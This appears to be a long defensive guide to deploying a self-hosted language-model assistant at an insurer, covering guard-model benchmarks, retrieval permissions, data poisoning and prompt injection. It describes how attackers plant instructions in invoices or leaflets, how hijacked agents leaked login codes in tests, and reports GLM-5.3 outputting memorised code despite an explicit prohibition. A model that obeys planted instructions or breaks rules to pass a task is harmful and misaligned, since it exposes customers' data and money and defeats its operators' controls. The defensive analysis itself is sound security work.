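Ollama, a common inference server, accepts requests only from the machine it runs on by default, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. Security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for such exposed servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, counts 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, so probably far fewer than 175,000 were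 open on any given day.

Over half of the servers were on telecom networks, which include home broadband, so many probably belonged to hobbyists. The survey shows that the mistake is easy to make, but it didn't measure how often insurers make it. People also search for these servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoy AI servers run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them attempts to map what was there.

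If the insurer's server only runs the model, a stranger who finds it can use its graphics processors to generate spam while the insurer pays for the electricity. No customer data leaks, because the weights contain no claims. The risk is much greater if the server can also fetch documents or call other software. About 48 percent of the servers in the survey advertised the ability to call tools, and SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, weak authentication and an open network the most severe risk it found.

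### One way in

The simplest arrangement is to let only one program, usually called a gateway, talk to the inference server. Each request from a customer then takes the same route:

1. The customer logs in, and the application attaches her verified identity to the request. Nothing she types can change it.
2. The gateway checks whether she has used up her allowance.
3. The guard model classifies her message.
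4. The gateway passes the request to the inference server, which sits on a private network and rejects any connection without the gateway's key.

Firms usually open other routes by accident. An engineer keeps a test copy running, an old version of the mobile app calls the server directly, or a nightly job that summarises complaints has its own connection. The insurer should try to connect to the server from the internet, an office laptop and another machine in the same data centre. All three attempts should fail, and the insurer should repeat them after every upgrade.

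The guard model will sometimes crash or take too long. If the gateway then lets messages through unchecked, anyone who can overload the guard can bypass it. It is safer to show the customer a phone number and a basic claims page until the guard recovers.

Limiting how many messages each customer can send slows down anyone trying to find a way past the checks by trial and error. Suppose honest customers rarely send more than 40 messages a day and the insurer allows 60. Trying 5,000 versions of a refused request would then take 84 days on one account. Getting more accounts is also harder than on a public chatbot, because each account belongs to a policyholder. An attacker who wants a hundred accounts has to buy a hundred policies or steal a hundred logins. Visitors who have not logged in should get a lower limit and no access to the claims lookup.

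### Writing the input policy

Once the insurer knows who is asking, it has to decide what they may ask. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts, and the same structure would help human reviewers. For the insurer they might contain the following:

- Instructions: classify the customer's message as "allow", "refuse" or "person", and return only that label and the number of the rule.
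- Definitions: "fraud" means obtaining a payment by a false statement, and "threat" means a statement that the customer may hurt somebody.
- Criteria: allow questions about cover, claims, crimes the customer has suffered, and complaints. Refuse requests for help with fraud, violence or getting at another customer's data. Pass to a person any sign that someone may be in danger.
- Examples: a few short messages close to the line, on both sides of it.

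The examples do much of the work, because an insurer's ordinary customers write about fires, burglaries and deaths.

| Customer's message | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone set fire to my shed. Am I covered?" | Allow | She is reporting a crime |
| "Do you pay if I caused the fire myself?" | Allow | Cover differs for accidents and deliberate damage, and the booklet explains how |
| "How do I make the fire look accidental?" | Refuse | He wants help with fraud |
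| "The thief left no marks. How could he have opened the lock?" | Allow | She needs to know what evidence to send; a check on the answer can stop instructions for opening locks |
| "Your assessor is a useless idiot." | Allow | Rude complaints are still complaints |
| "I know where your assessor lives." | Person | It may be a threat |
| "My husband is on this policy. He must not see my new address." | Person | She may be escaping violence, and an automatic letter could reveal where she is |
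| "Since the fire I don't see the point in going on." | Person | She may be suicidal |

Some messages match two rules, so the policy has to state that danger to life takes priority. For example, if a man asks how to fake a theft and says he will kill himself if his insurance claim fails, his message should go to a human. OpenAI also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" because they make the policy ambiguous. It says the best length for a policy is 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can process about 10,000.

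Neither the policy nor DeepSeek's review prompt can determine whose data a customer may see. If a customer asks about her mother's claim, the application has to check whether the mother has authorised her to see it.

Before the deployer gives the policy to any model, two staff members could use it to label the same 200 old messages separately. If they disagree about a message, the policy is probably unclear there, and a guard model will do no better.

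### How guard models reach a verdict

Most guard models are language models retrained to classify text instead of replying to it. For a fixed-category guard, the developer defines categories such as violence, hate and self-harm, collects labelled examples of each, and trains the model on them, so the definitions end up in the weights. Meta's Llama Guard 4 works this way, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) notes that the model automatically applies its own categories to whatever it receives. Many guards score how likely the text is to be unsafe, and the deployer's software blocks anything above a chosen threshold.

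Other guards read a policy along with each message, so the insurer can change a rule without retraining the guard. Shieldstral, released in July 2026, takes the policy, a question about it and the text, and returns a single score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, which takes longer but lets a reviewer read that reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material and may not reflect the policy.

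A guard model with fixed categories has no category for a risk as specific as revealing a customer's address to a husband who must not learn it. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* lists, among the reasons companies find guard models ineffective, categories that don't fit the company and text unlike anything in the guard's training data.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a guard model's bad fit can matter. It drew rules from 17 regulatory sources and generated requests that broke or respected them, writing these directly in 13 language settings rather than translating them. On the simplest requests, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94 percent of the violations, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 44 percent and Llama Guard 4 30 percent. But gpt-oss-safeguard also flagged 27 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 6 percent for Qwen3Guard and 4 percent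 for Llama Guard 4. When requests were disguised as professional inquiries, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72 percent of the violations with almost no false alarms, while Qwen3Guard caught 4 percent.

This comparison overstates how well gpt-oss-safeguard would work for the insurer, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the specific rule that each request might break. The insurer can't know in advance which rule a message will break, so it has to supply them all. The harmless requests were near copies of the harmful ones, so 27 percent is far higher than ordinary questions about premiums would produce.

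A guard model reads what the customer writes, so a customer can try to give it instructions. When OpenAI tested how well its models followed their instructions while a user tried to override them, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.51 out of 1 and the model it was based on scored 0.64. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the result may not apply to classification. The insurer's software should still accept only the labels it expects, treat anything else as a failed check, and never show the guard's text to a customer.

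### Independent comparisons of open guard models

Developers' tables tend to rank their own guard model first, but two recent comparisons come from researchers who had no guard model of their own in the test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 English requests, including 145 that Young wrote or commissioned for the study and that could not have been in any guard's training data.

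Wu and colleagues report F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful items that a guard catches) with precision (the share of its flags that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Young's percentages for harmful requests caught and harmless requests allowed are easier to use, because subtracting them from 100 gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

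| Guard model | TRACE, English requests: F1 (%) | TRACE, Chinese requests: F1 (%) | Young: harmful caught (%) | Young: harmless allowed (%) | Young: right on new requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 90.6 | 93.2 | – | – | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 87.5 | 91.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87.3 | 92.3 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 41.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86.1 | 89.9 | – | – | – |
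| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 73.3 | 21.8 | 97.3 | 24.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 69.1 | 57.4 | – | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 | 64.5 | 32.2 | 95.9 | 29.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 47.1 | 53.0 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 51.0 |

In both tests, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard scored well above the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models. Llama Guard's very low score in Young's test may be partly because about three quarters of the harmful requests came from collections of jailbreaks. A guard that looks for harmful subjects may let through a manipulative request that doesn't name one.

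Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on published requests to 33.8 percent on the new ones. The published requests may have been in its training data. The new ones were also harder, since many put a harmful request into plausible professional language, and we can't tell from Young's data how much each factor contributed. With only 145 new requests, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so Qwen3Guard and WildGuard may be equally good on them. The smallest Llama Guard did best of the guards in the table on the new requests, but mostly because it flags so much. It blocked 36 percent of harmless requests. A guard that blocked everything would have scored 93 percent on the new requests, since 135 of the 145 were harmful. The last column matters most for an insurer, because a fraudster who writes to one is likely to sound like a reasonable customer.

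Almost every guard did better in Chinese than in English. The Chinese requests may simply have been easier, and the result is little evidence that the guards work well in Turkish or Polish. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) tested their own guard in 17 languages, using it to check answers rather than requests. Its miss rate was 4.6 percent in English and 22.2 percent in Hindi, although its average F1 across the languages was higher than that of any guard they compared it with. OpenAI has published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they come from exam questions in a chat setting and do not measure how well the model classifies content under a policy.

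The insurer should therefore measure misses and false alarms separately for each language its customers use, using test messages written by native speakers. It should also check whether the language the policy is written in affects the results. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* compared English and Farsi and found that scores differed under identical policies.

### Why 46 percent can be a respectable score

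OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the model matched the reference label on every policy in the input. A message labelled correctly for fraud, threats and self-harm but wrongly for insults counted as a failure. The larger version was right 46.3 percent of the time by this measure, and the smaller one 43.6 percent. A firm that didn't know how the answers were scored might reject both versions because of these figures.

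Small errors add up quickly under this rule. If the test used ten policies and the model was right 92.6 percent of the time on each, with independent errors, it would get all ten right 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 46 percent of the time. With five policies, about 86 percent accuracy on each would give the same result. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the combined score.

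Other models also scored low on the test. OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2 percent, the original gpt-oss models about 32 percent, and OpenAI's internal classifier 52.2 percent. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9 percent on an older public dataset, using one set of policies.

Exact matching is also a poor measure of harm to the insurer, because it treats a missed suicide threat and a wrongly flagged insult as equally bad. The insurer needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for each rule. It should also keep the number of rules down, since OpenAI finds that each extra policy in the input slightly reduces accuracy.

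### A hundred harmful requests among 100,000

Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 100,000 daily requests are harmful, and that the guard has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Either rate would be good by the standard of the tests above. The guard catches 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. The share of flags that are right is

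90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8 percent

The guard flags about eleven requests from honest customers for every harmful request it catches. It is no worse than its test results suggested, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. In TRACE, 57 percent of the requests were harmful, and with that mix about 99 percent of the same guard's flags would be correct.

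*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) makes the same point about its own guard. The guard's precision of 0.733 was measured on deliberately difficult messages, and the paper warns against reading such figures as rates for real traffic. The insurer also doesn't know at the start what share of its requests are harmful. If 10 a day were harmful instead of 100, fewer than 1 percent of flags would be correct.

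### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the guard flag less, so false alarms fall and misses rise. Guards usually show this pattern, which the rates below illustrate. The second row repeats the example above, and the other rows are invented.

| Threshold | Miss rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
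| Low | 5 | 3 | 95 | 5 | 2,997 | 3 |
| Middle | 10 | 1 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8 |
| High | 20 | 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 300 | 21 |
| Very high | 40 | 0.05 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 |

Going from "very high" to "high" catches 20 more harmful requests and flags 250 more harmless ones, or about 12 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Going from "middle" to "low" catches only 5 more and flags 1,998 more harmless ones, or about 400 for each. Whether the extra catches are worth the false flags depends on what the insurer does with a flag. If a flag only adds a helpline number to the answer, 400 unnecessary ones do little damage, but if it ends the conversation, the insurer cuts off 400 customers who may have been reporting a burglary.

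For this reason each rule should have its own threshold. In Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails*, the chief executive of a guard-software company describes two customers with different needs. One is a counselling service for young people that needs very high sensitivity to self-harm, and the other handles complaints and flags only the worst insults. The insurer is a little like both, so it could set a low threshold for danger to life and a high one for bad language.

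A threshold means little by itself, because a guard's scores can differ from how often it is right. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap, called the calibration error, on public test sets. It was about 10 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 14 for Qwen3Guard and 26 for the small Granite Guardian. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten such messages are harmful, and in the insurer's mostly harmless traffic the share will usually be much lower. Shieldstral's default threshold of 0.5 is only a starting point.

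### A trial run without blocking

The insurer can measure its own rates by running the guard on live messages for a week or two, recording every verdict but blocking nothing. Staff should still act on threats and signs of suicide from the first day.

The middle row of the table works out to about 7,600 flags a week. By reading a random 400 of them, staff could estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, what share are correct. They would also see which rules cause the false alarms, and could often fix a rule by adding one harmless example to the policy.

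Misses are much harder to measure. Only 10 of the roughly 98,900 unflagged requests each day are harmful, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would most likely find none. The insurer needs to test the filter on a prepared set of harmful messages. With 300 messages, a measured miss rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The messages must resemble what a dishonest policyholder would write, or the result will be as misleading as the published tests that Qwen3Guard did so well on.

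### Delay and cost

At 100,000 requests a day, the guard handles a little over one a second on average and perhaps five or six at busy times, which a small classifier can do easily. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its 0.3-billion-parameter guard had delays up to 16.6 times shorter than those of much larger guards with similar accuracy. A guard that reads a 500-token policy with every message processes 50 million tokens of policy a day in addition to the messages themselves, although some servers can store the processed policy and reuse it. If the guard also writes out its reasoning, each check may take seconds.

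To shorten the customer's wait, the guard can run while the application searches the policy booklets. Only the claims lookup and the reply have to wait for its result. OpenAI sometimes lets its internal classifier finish after the user has the answer. This is faster, but the result can come too late, as DeepSeek's retractions can.

OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the slower model reads, much as DeepSeek uses its keyword list. Suppose the insurer runs a small classifier at the table's "low" setting, and gpt-oss-safeguard reviews the flagged messages as accurately as the reviewing model did in the earlier example of a copied DeepSeek filter. Together they would catch as many harmful requests as the "middle" setting, with less than a third of the false alarms. The gain would be smaller in practice because the two guards would often misclassify the same messages.

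Staff time may well cost more than hardware. At three minutes each, reading all 1,089 flags from the "middle" setting would take 54 hours a day, or about seven full-time people. The insurer therefore can't have staff read every flag. It could give most refused customers a short explanation and a way to object, and have staff review only cases of possible danger to life and those where the customer objects.

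### Signs of a badly set filter

Some faults show up in the daily figures long before anyone repeats a formal test:

- Customers reword a blocked question and then get an ordinary answer. The guard is probably reacting to single words.
- Staff overturn nearly every flag under one rule. Its threshold is too low, or the policy lacks a harmless example.
- Messages in one language draw several times as many flags as the rest. The guard may be weak in that language, but someone should read a sample before raising the threshold, in case the fraud is real.
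- Flags fall to almost nothing overnight. A faulty update or a new route around the gateway is more likely than a sudden outbreak of honesty. A change in the wording of the prompt around each message can also do damage: in Young's tests it moved the accuracy of one small guard between 49 and 69 percent.
- The claims department finds frauds that customers openly discussed with the assistant, and the guard flagged none of them. The threshold is too high, or no rule covers what they asked.
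- Reviewers clear each flag within seconds. One security executive told Help Net Security that alert fatigue can quickly become a problem, and a reviewer who has just seen eleven false alarms in a row will be inclined to dismiss the twelfth message too.

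## Controlling retrieved documents and the actions they can trigger

Customers type only a small part of the model's input. A question about a burst pipe might take 30 tokens, while the five passages that the application adds from booklets and claims files can easily take 1,000. A guard model that checks only the customer's message does not screen those passages, some of which the insurer did not write.

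### How a document reaches the model

Retrieval has four steps, and the insurer can place a check at each of them.

1. Splitting. A program cuts each document into passages, often single paragraphs. Before this step, somebody can confirm who wrote the document and whether it is still in force. The program should also copy the document's access rights onto every passage, because a loose paragraph carries no sign of where it came from.
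2. Indexing. The program stores the passages in a form it can search quickly. A keyword index records which words occur where. A vector index stores a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning, so that "leak" can match "burst pipe". Screening the text at this point means screening each passage once instead of every time a customer's question brings it up.
3. Search. When a question arrives, the program scores the passages by how closely they resemble it and returns the best few. This is where it should exclude any passage that this customer may not read.
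4. Insertion. The application joins its standing instructions, the passages and the question into one text. It can label each passage with its source and date, or drop one that looks suspicious.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the last step as a formula, in which RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation:

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Here i is the instruction, D the retrieved passages, q the question, G the model and r its reply. The sign ⊕ means joining texts according to a template. Nothing in G's weights guarantees that the model will treat i as an order and D only as information.

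Retrieval may show a customer a passage she has no right to read, or lead the model to rely on a false one. A retrieved passage may also contain instructions that the model follows. Even passages that are true, permitted and harmless can make the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A defence against one of these failures usually does little to prevent the others.

### Documents a customer may not read

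The safest assumption is that a customer can read anything that enters the model's input. The insurer can tell the model to keep a passage confidential, but *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) cites several studies of attacks that recover private text from a document store by questioning the assistant connected to it.

The permission check therefore has to come before the search. Some systems search everything and then delete the forbidden passages from the results. Suppose a shopkeeper asks about alarms, and the five best matches are security surveys of other companies' buildings. After the deletion, the model has nothing to answer from, and if the deletion fails, the shopkeeper learns how to get into another company's warehouse. If the search covers only the passages he may read, the model can answer from the best five of those.

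For most of its documents, the insurer can use a simple arrangement in which the customer assistant's index contains only booklets and guidance that any customer may read. Letters, invoices and surveys go into a separate store, filed by claim or policy number, and the application searches only the files under the logged-in customer's numbers. The customer assistant then never retrieves an internal guide to spotting staged burglaries, however well the guide matches a question.

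Permissions also change. If a couple divorces and one of them leaves the policy, the claims system may be updated the same day while the index still holds last month's access rights. The search should look up current rights for each request, or the insurer should decide how many hours of delay it can accept. A simple test is to ask the same 50 questions from two customers' accounts and compare the passages retrieved. Comparing only the answers can miss a fault, because the model may have received a forbidden passage without using it.

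For the claims lookup, the application should likewise take the customer number from the login and ignore any number the model writes. Otherwise, anything that can influence the model can influence whose claim the lookup returns.

### False and outdated documents

The search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so a false passage that closely matches what customers ask can rank above a true one worded differently. Researchers call deliberately planting false documents data poisoning. For example, a dishonest repair firm would profit if the assistant named it as the insurer's approved plumber. If the index includes an internal website that every employee can edit, the firm needs only one stolen login or one bribed employee to plant that claim.

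The leaflet that led to the fallen ceiling did its damage without an attacker, but the same controls deal with both accidental and deliberate harm. Each document in the shared index should have a named owner, a second person who approved it, and an expiry date after which the program removes its passages. When someone withdraws a document, they should delete both the file and the index's copy of its text. Somebody should then check the removal by asking the assistant a question that the document used to answer. Checking the assistant's answer against its source will not reveal an error in the source, because the two will match.

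Text from outsiders should stay out of the shared index. A plumber's invoice, for example, should go in a separate store for the claim it supports, where only questions about that claim can retrieve it. The plumber can still give a false price, but the invoice can't change the assistant's answers about other claims.

### Harmless documents that weaken refusals

An and colleagues at Bloomberg and two American universities tested whether an assistant that answers only from approved documents is safer than one that answers from memory. They put 5,592 harmful questions to each of eleven models from 2023 and 2024, with and without retrieval. For the retrieval runs, they used a keyword search to find the five best matches among 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. They used a guard model, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers.

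Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval than without it. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 percent to 9.2 percent, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

Only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question, though the paragraphs are an obvious possible source of harm because Wikipedia describes poisons and computer viruses. The table separates those sets from the rest.

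| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval (%) | With safe passages (%) | With unsafe passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

An unsafe passage does far more harm than a safe one, but unsafe passages are rare, and about 82 percent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe passages. If the insurer's customers sent 100 such questions a day, an unsafe-answer rate of 0.3 percent would mean about one unsafe answer every three days, and a rate of 7.9 percent would mean about eight a day.

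Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it also declined 22 percent of harmless questions when given passages. It often failed to find the answer, which looked like caution.

An and colleagues read a sample of the answers and saw two patterns. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a bad use, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to avoid the police. At other times it added its own knowledge, despite being told to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse bare questions, and that a request to summarise sources is too unlike a bare question to trigger a refusal. Even one passage changed the models' behaviour, and more passages tended to make it worse.

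The retrieved passages may not explain all of the increase, because the models also received a different instruction in the retrieval runs. A passage also counted as unsafe only if two judging models agreed, so some harmful passages were probably counted as safe, although a manual check of a sample supported the method.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser repeated the test in September 2026 with tighter controls and confirmed only part of the result. They wrote questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles and put 346 of these questions to five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered with no passages, with passages that included the answer, with passages on the same subject that lacked the answer, and with random harmless passages. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three guard models flagged it.

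All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the passages contained the answer, much as O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied missing biology knowledge through the input. When the passages were only on the same subject, the rate of unsafe answers stayed near or below its level without retrieval for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly from a low level for Phi, and rose clearly for Qwen. All five were safest with random passages, so a longer input does not by itself weaken refusals.

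The question is unsettled, even among Llama models. An and colleagues found a large increase with Llama-3-8B and safe passages, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found none with the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. The newer model may be better trained. The results may also differ because the 2026 questions asked for specific facts, which a small model can't supply from memory even if it doesn't refuse. The earlier questions included more open requests, such as writing a misleading speech, that don't require rare facts.

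An insurer can't tell from these results whether retrieval will make its own model less safe, so it has to run its refusal tests with retrieval switched on and its real booklets in the index. Qwen-2.5-7B ranked third of the five for safety without retrieval and last in two of the three retrieval conditions, so a checkpoint chosen by its ordinary refusal score could be among the least safe once retrieval is on. The insurer should also retrieve no more passages than the answers need, and skip retrieval when the guard model has already refused the question.

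### Instructions planted in documents

Prompt injection is a greater concern for the insurer because it can make the assistant act. CAISI also calls it agent hijacking. An attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may read, hoping the agent will leave its task and do something harmful, such as sending out the user's private data. An agent here is a model that can use tools, so the insurer's assistant is one if it can look up claims.

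The customer in such a case has done nothing wrong. She is logged in, within her daily allowance, and asking a polite question. The attacker may never have opened the assistant, so the insurer may have no account to ban.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of three open-weight DeepSeek models tested how readily they follow planted instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in one test the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of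 attempts, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

In a statement accompanying the announcement, the commerce secretary said relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", so the government wasn't a neutral party. But the gap is large, and CAISI ran the downloaded DeepSeek weights locally, as a self-hosting firm would.

GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's July 2026 tests. It resisted every publicly known attack, but tailored attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models. The evidence from the public attacks is broader. CAISI tested those on four malicious tasks, using the attack that had worked best on each model in a trial round before it counted any results. It tested the tailored attacks on only one malicious task and one route into the model's input, with five runs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, so an insurer that added its own might narrow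 the gap.

Resistance to known attacks is the less informative of these results. In a post on its testing methods, CAISI argues that evaluations have to adapt because a system that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. The insurer also cannot assume that the next version will do as well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) mention a newer CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2's successor, but that assessment deals with the model's skill at hacking.

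### Ten failures a day

Suppose 500 of the insurer's 100,000 daily requests bring a planted instruction into the model's input, and 2 percent of those instructions succeed. The assistant then fails

500 × 0.02 = 10 times a day

Even if the insurer's model ignored 98 percent of planted instructions, an excellent test result, it would still follow about 3,650 a year, or ten a day. Making the model ten times as resistant would still let one attack a day succeed.

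The 2 percent is an average, and the failures may be concentrated in a few documents. If one planted document in fifty is worded so that the model obeys it, that document may work nearly every time a question retrieves it. All ten failures could come from one repair firm's invoices, and the firm would then have good reason to send more.

A small test can't rule this out. If the insurer tries 300 planted instructions and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would allow five failures a day. When no trial succeeds, statisticians use 3 divided by the number of trials as a rough upper limit on the rate.

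The insurer can also reduce the 500. An instruction planted in a shared leaflet reaches everyone whose question matches the leaflet. The same instruction in one claim's invoice might reach three requests a day, which at a 2 percent failure rate would cause one failure about every 17 days. Keeping outsiders' text out of the shared index could therefore prevent more failures than switching to a more resistant model.

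The damage from each failure depends on what the assistant is authorized to do. The table is based on the assumption that a hijacked reply can reveal three strangers' claims or redirect one repair payment of 2,000 euros.

| What the assistant may do | What a planted instruction can achieve | Ten successes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Read booklets only | False advice, or a link to a fake website | Ten customers misled |
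| Read the logged-in customer's claims | The same, and a false account of her claim; her data leaks if the reply can reach an outsider | Ten customers misled or exposed |
| Read every claim | Strangers' claims in the reply | 30 people's details exposed |
| Change the logged-in customer's claims | A payment to somebody else's account | 20,000 euros misdirected |
| Change every claim | Many changes from one document | Limited only by how many calls the assistant may make |

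Security engineers call the remedy least privilege, which means giving a program no more access than its task requires. Answering "What has happened to my claim?" requires read access to one customer's claims, but probably not to her bank details or medical reports. The lookup should connect to the claims database through a read-only account, so that instructions hidden in a document cannot make it change a record. The insurer can also cap lookups per conversation and remove links to outside websites from replies, since such links are one way a hijacked reply could send data out.

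Telling the model "never change a claim" is a poor substitute for these limits. The security company Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly output it anyway to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The test involved no attacker. An assistant might likewise change a claim, despite being told not to, to help a customer in a hurry.

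A firm just starting out should probably give its assistant read-only access. When a customer wants to change something, the assistant can send her to the ordinary online form, which already has checks. This takes her a minute longer, but it means a planted instruction can no longer make the assistant move money.

### Screening, markers and labels

Read-only access does not prevent misleading answers, so the insurer also has reason to make attacks less likely to succeed. It can run a guard model over documents as they arrive, screening shared booklets once and uploads on the day they come in. But claims letters contain legitimate instructions, such as "Send photographs within 14 days" and "Do not admit fault to the other driver", so a guard model that flags every command will flag much of the index. The insurer can tune it to look for text that addresses an AI system or mentions other customers'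 claims, but an attacker who knows this can word the instruction differently.

Adding more AI checks has limits too. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, counts 18 that rely heavily on a second language model, which requires more computation. A second model can also be fooled. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI combined two ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack on ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product with several AI-based protections. The attack got past those protections about half the time, so an insurer that moved to a hosted service would still face the problem.

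Another approach is to mark the retrieved text clearly and tell the model to treat everything between the markers as information. This is easy to do and helps somewhat, but it works only if the model follows that instruction, which some developers train models to do. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, compared Meta's SecAlign models, which have had such training, with the Llama models they came from. The training was the only one of the three defences in that part of the study that measurably improved security. A self-hosting firm can choose a checkpoint trained this way or fine-tune its own, but if it fine-tunes, it has to repeat the refusal tests that any change to the weights requires.

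Labels can do more than markers if ordinary software enforces them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which every piece of data has one label for whether the insurer trusts it and another for whether it is public or secret. Anything the system makes from several pieces takes the more cautious label of each kind, so a reply based on a booklet (trusted, public) and a plumber's invoice (untrusted, secret) is untrusted and secret. The software can then withhold secret data from anyone who is not on the data's list of readers, and block changes to a claim when untrusted text may have influenced those changes.

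This works even if the hijacking succeeds, because the software does not rely on the model's judgment. But it soon becomes restrictive. Once the model has read one invoice, everything it writes is untrusted, so the software has to block every sensitive action for the rest of the conversation.

### A planner that never reads the documents

Dividing the work between two models avoids this problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed the pattern in 2023, and CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on it. Suppose a customer asks, "Has my plumber's invoice arrived, and will you pay all of it?"

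1. A planning model sees her question and the list of tools, but no documents. It writes a short program: find the newest invoice on this claim, extract the total, compare it with the policy limit, and report the result.
2. A second model, in quarantine, reads the invoice. It has no tools, and it has to return a number.
3. Ordinary software stores the number under a name such as "total", with its labels attached. The planning model can refer to the name but never sees what the invoice says.
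4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the insurer's policy and blocks anything the policy forbids.

If the invoice contains an instruction to list other people's claims, only the quarantined model reads it. The software rejects such a list because it accepts only a number, and no step in the plan would have fetched one. The plumber can still give a false total, but nothing worse. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a related system, FIDES, which puts a tool's result behind such a name only when the result is less trusted than what the planning model has already read. Trusted booklets can therefore go directly to the planning model.

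Some requests can't be planned in advance. If a customer says, "The assessor's letter lists what you need from me, please deal with it," nobody can write the plan without reading the letter. The 2026 survey found that 34 of its 41 defences could not handle tasks of this kind, because they follow only the user's own words. The insurer can give the customer a summary of the letter and let her choose what to do next. The summary is free text, so it can still contain a lie, but it can't start a lookup.

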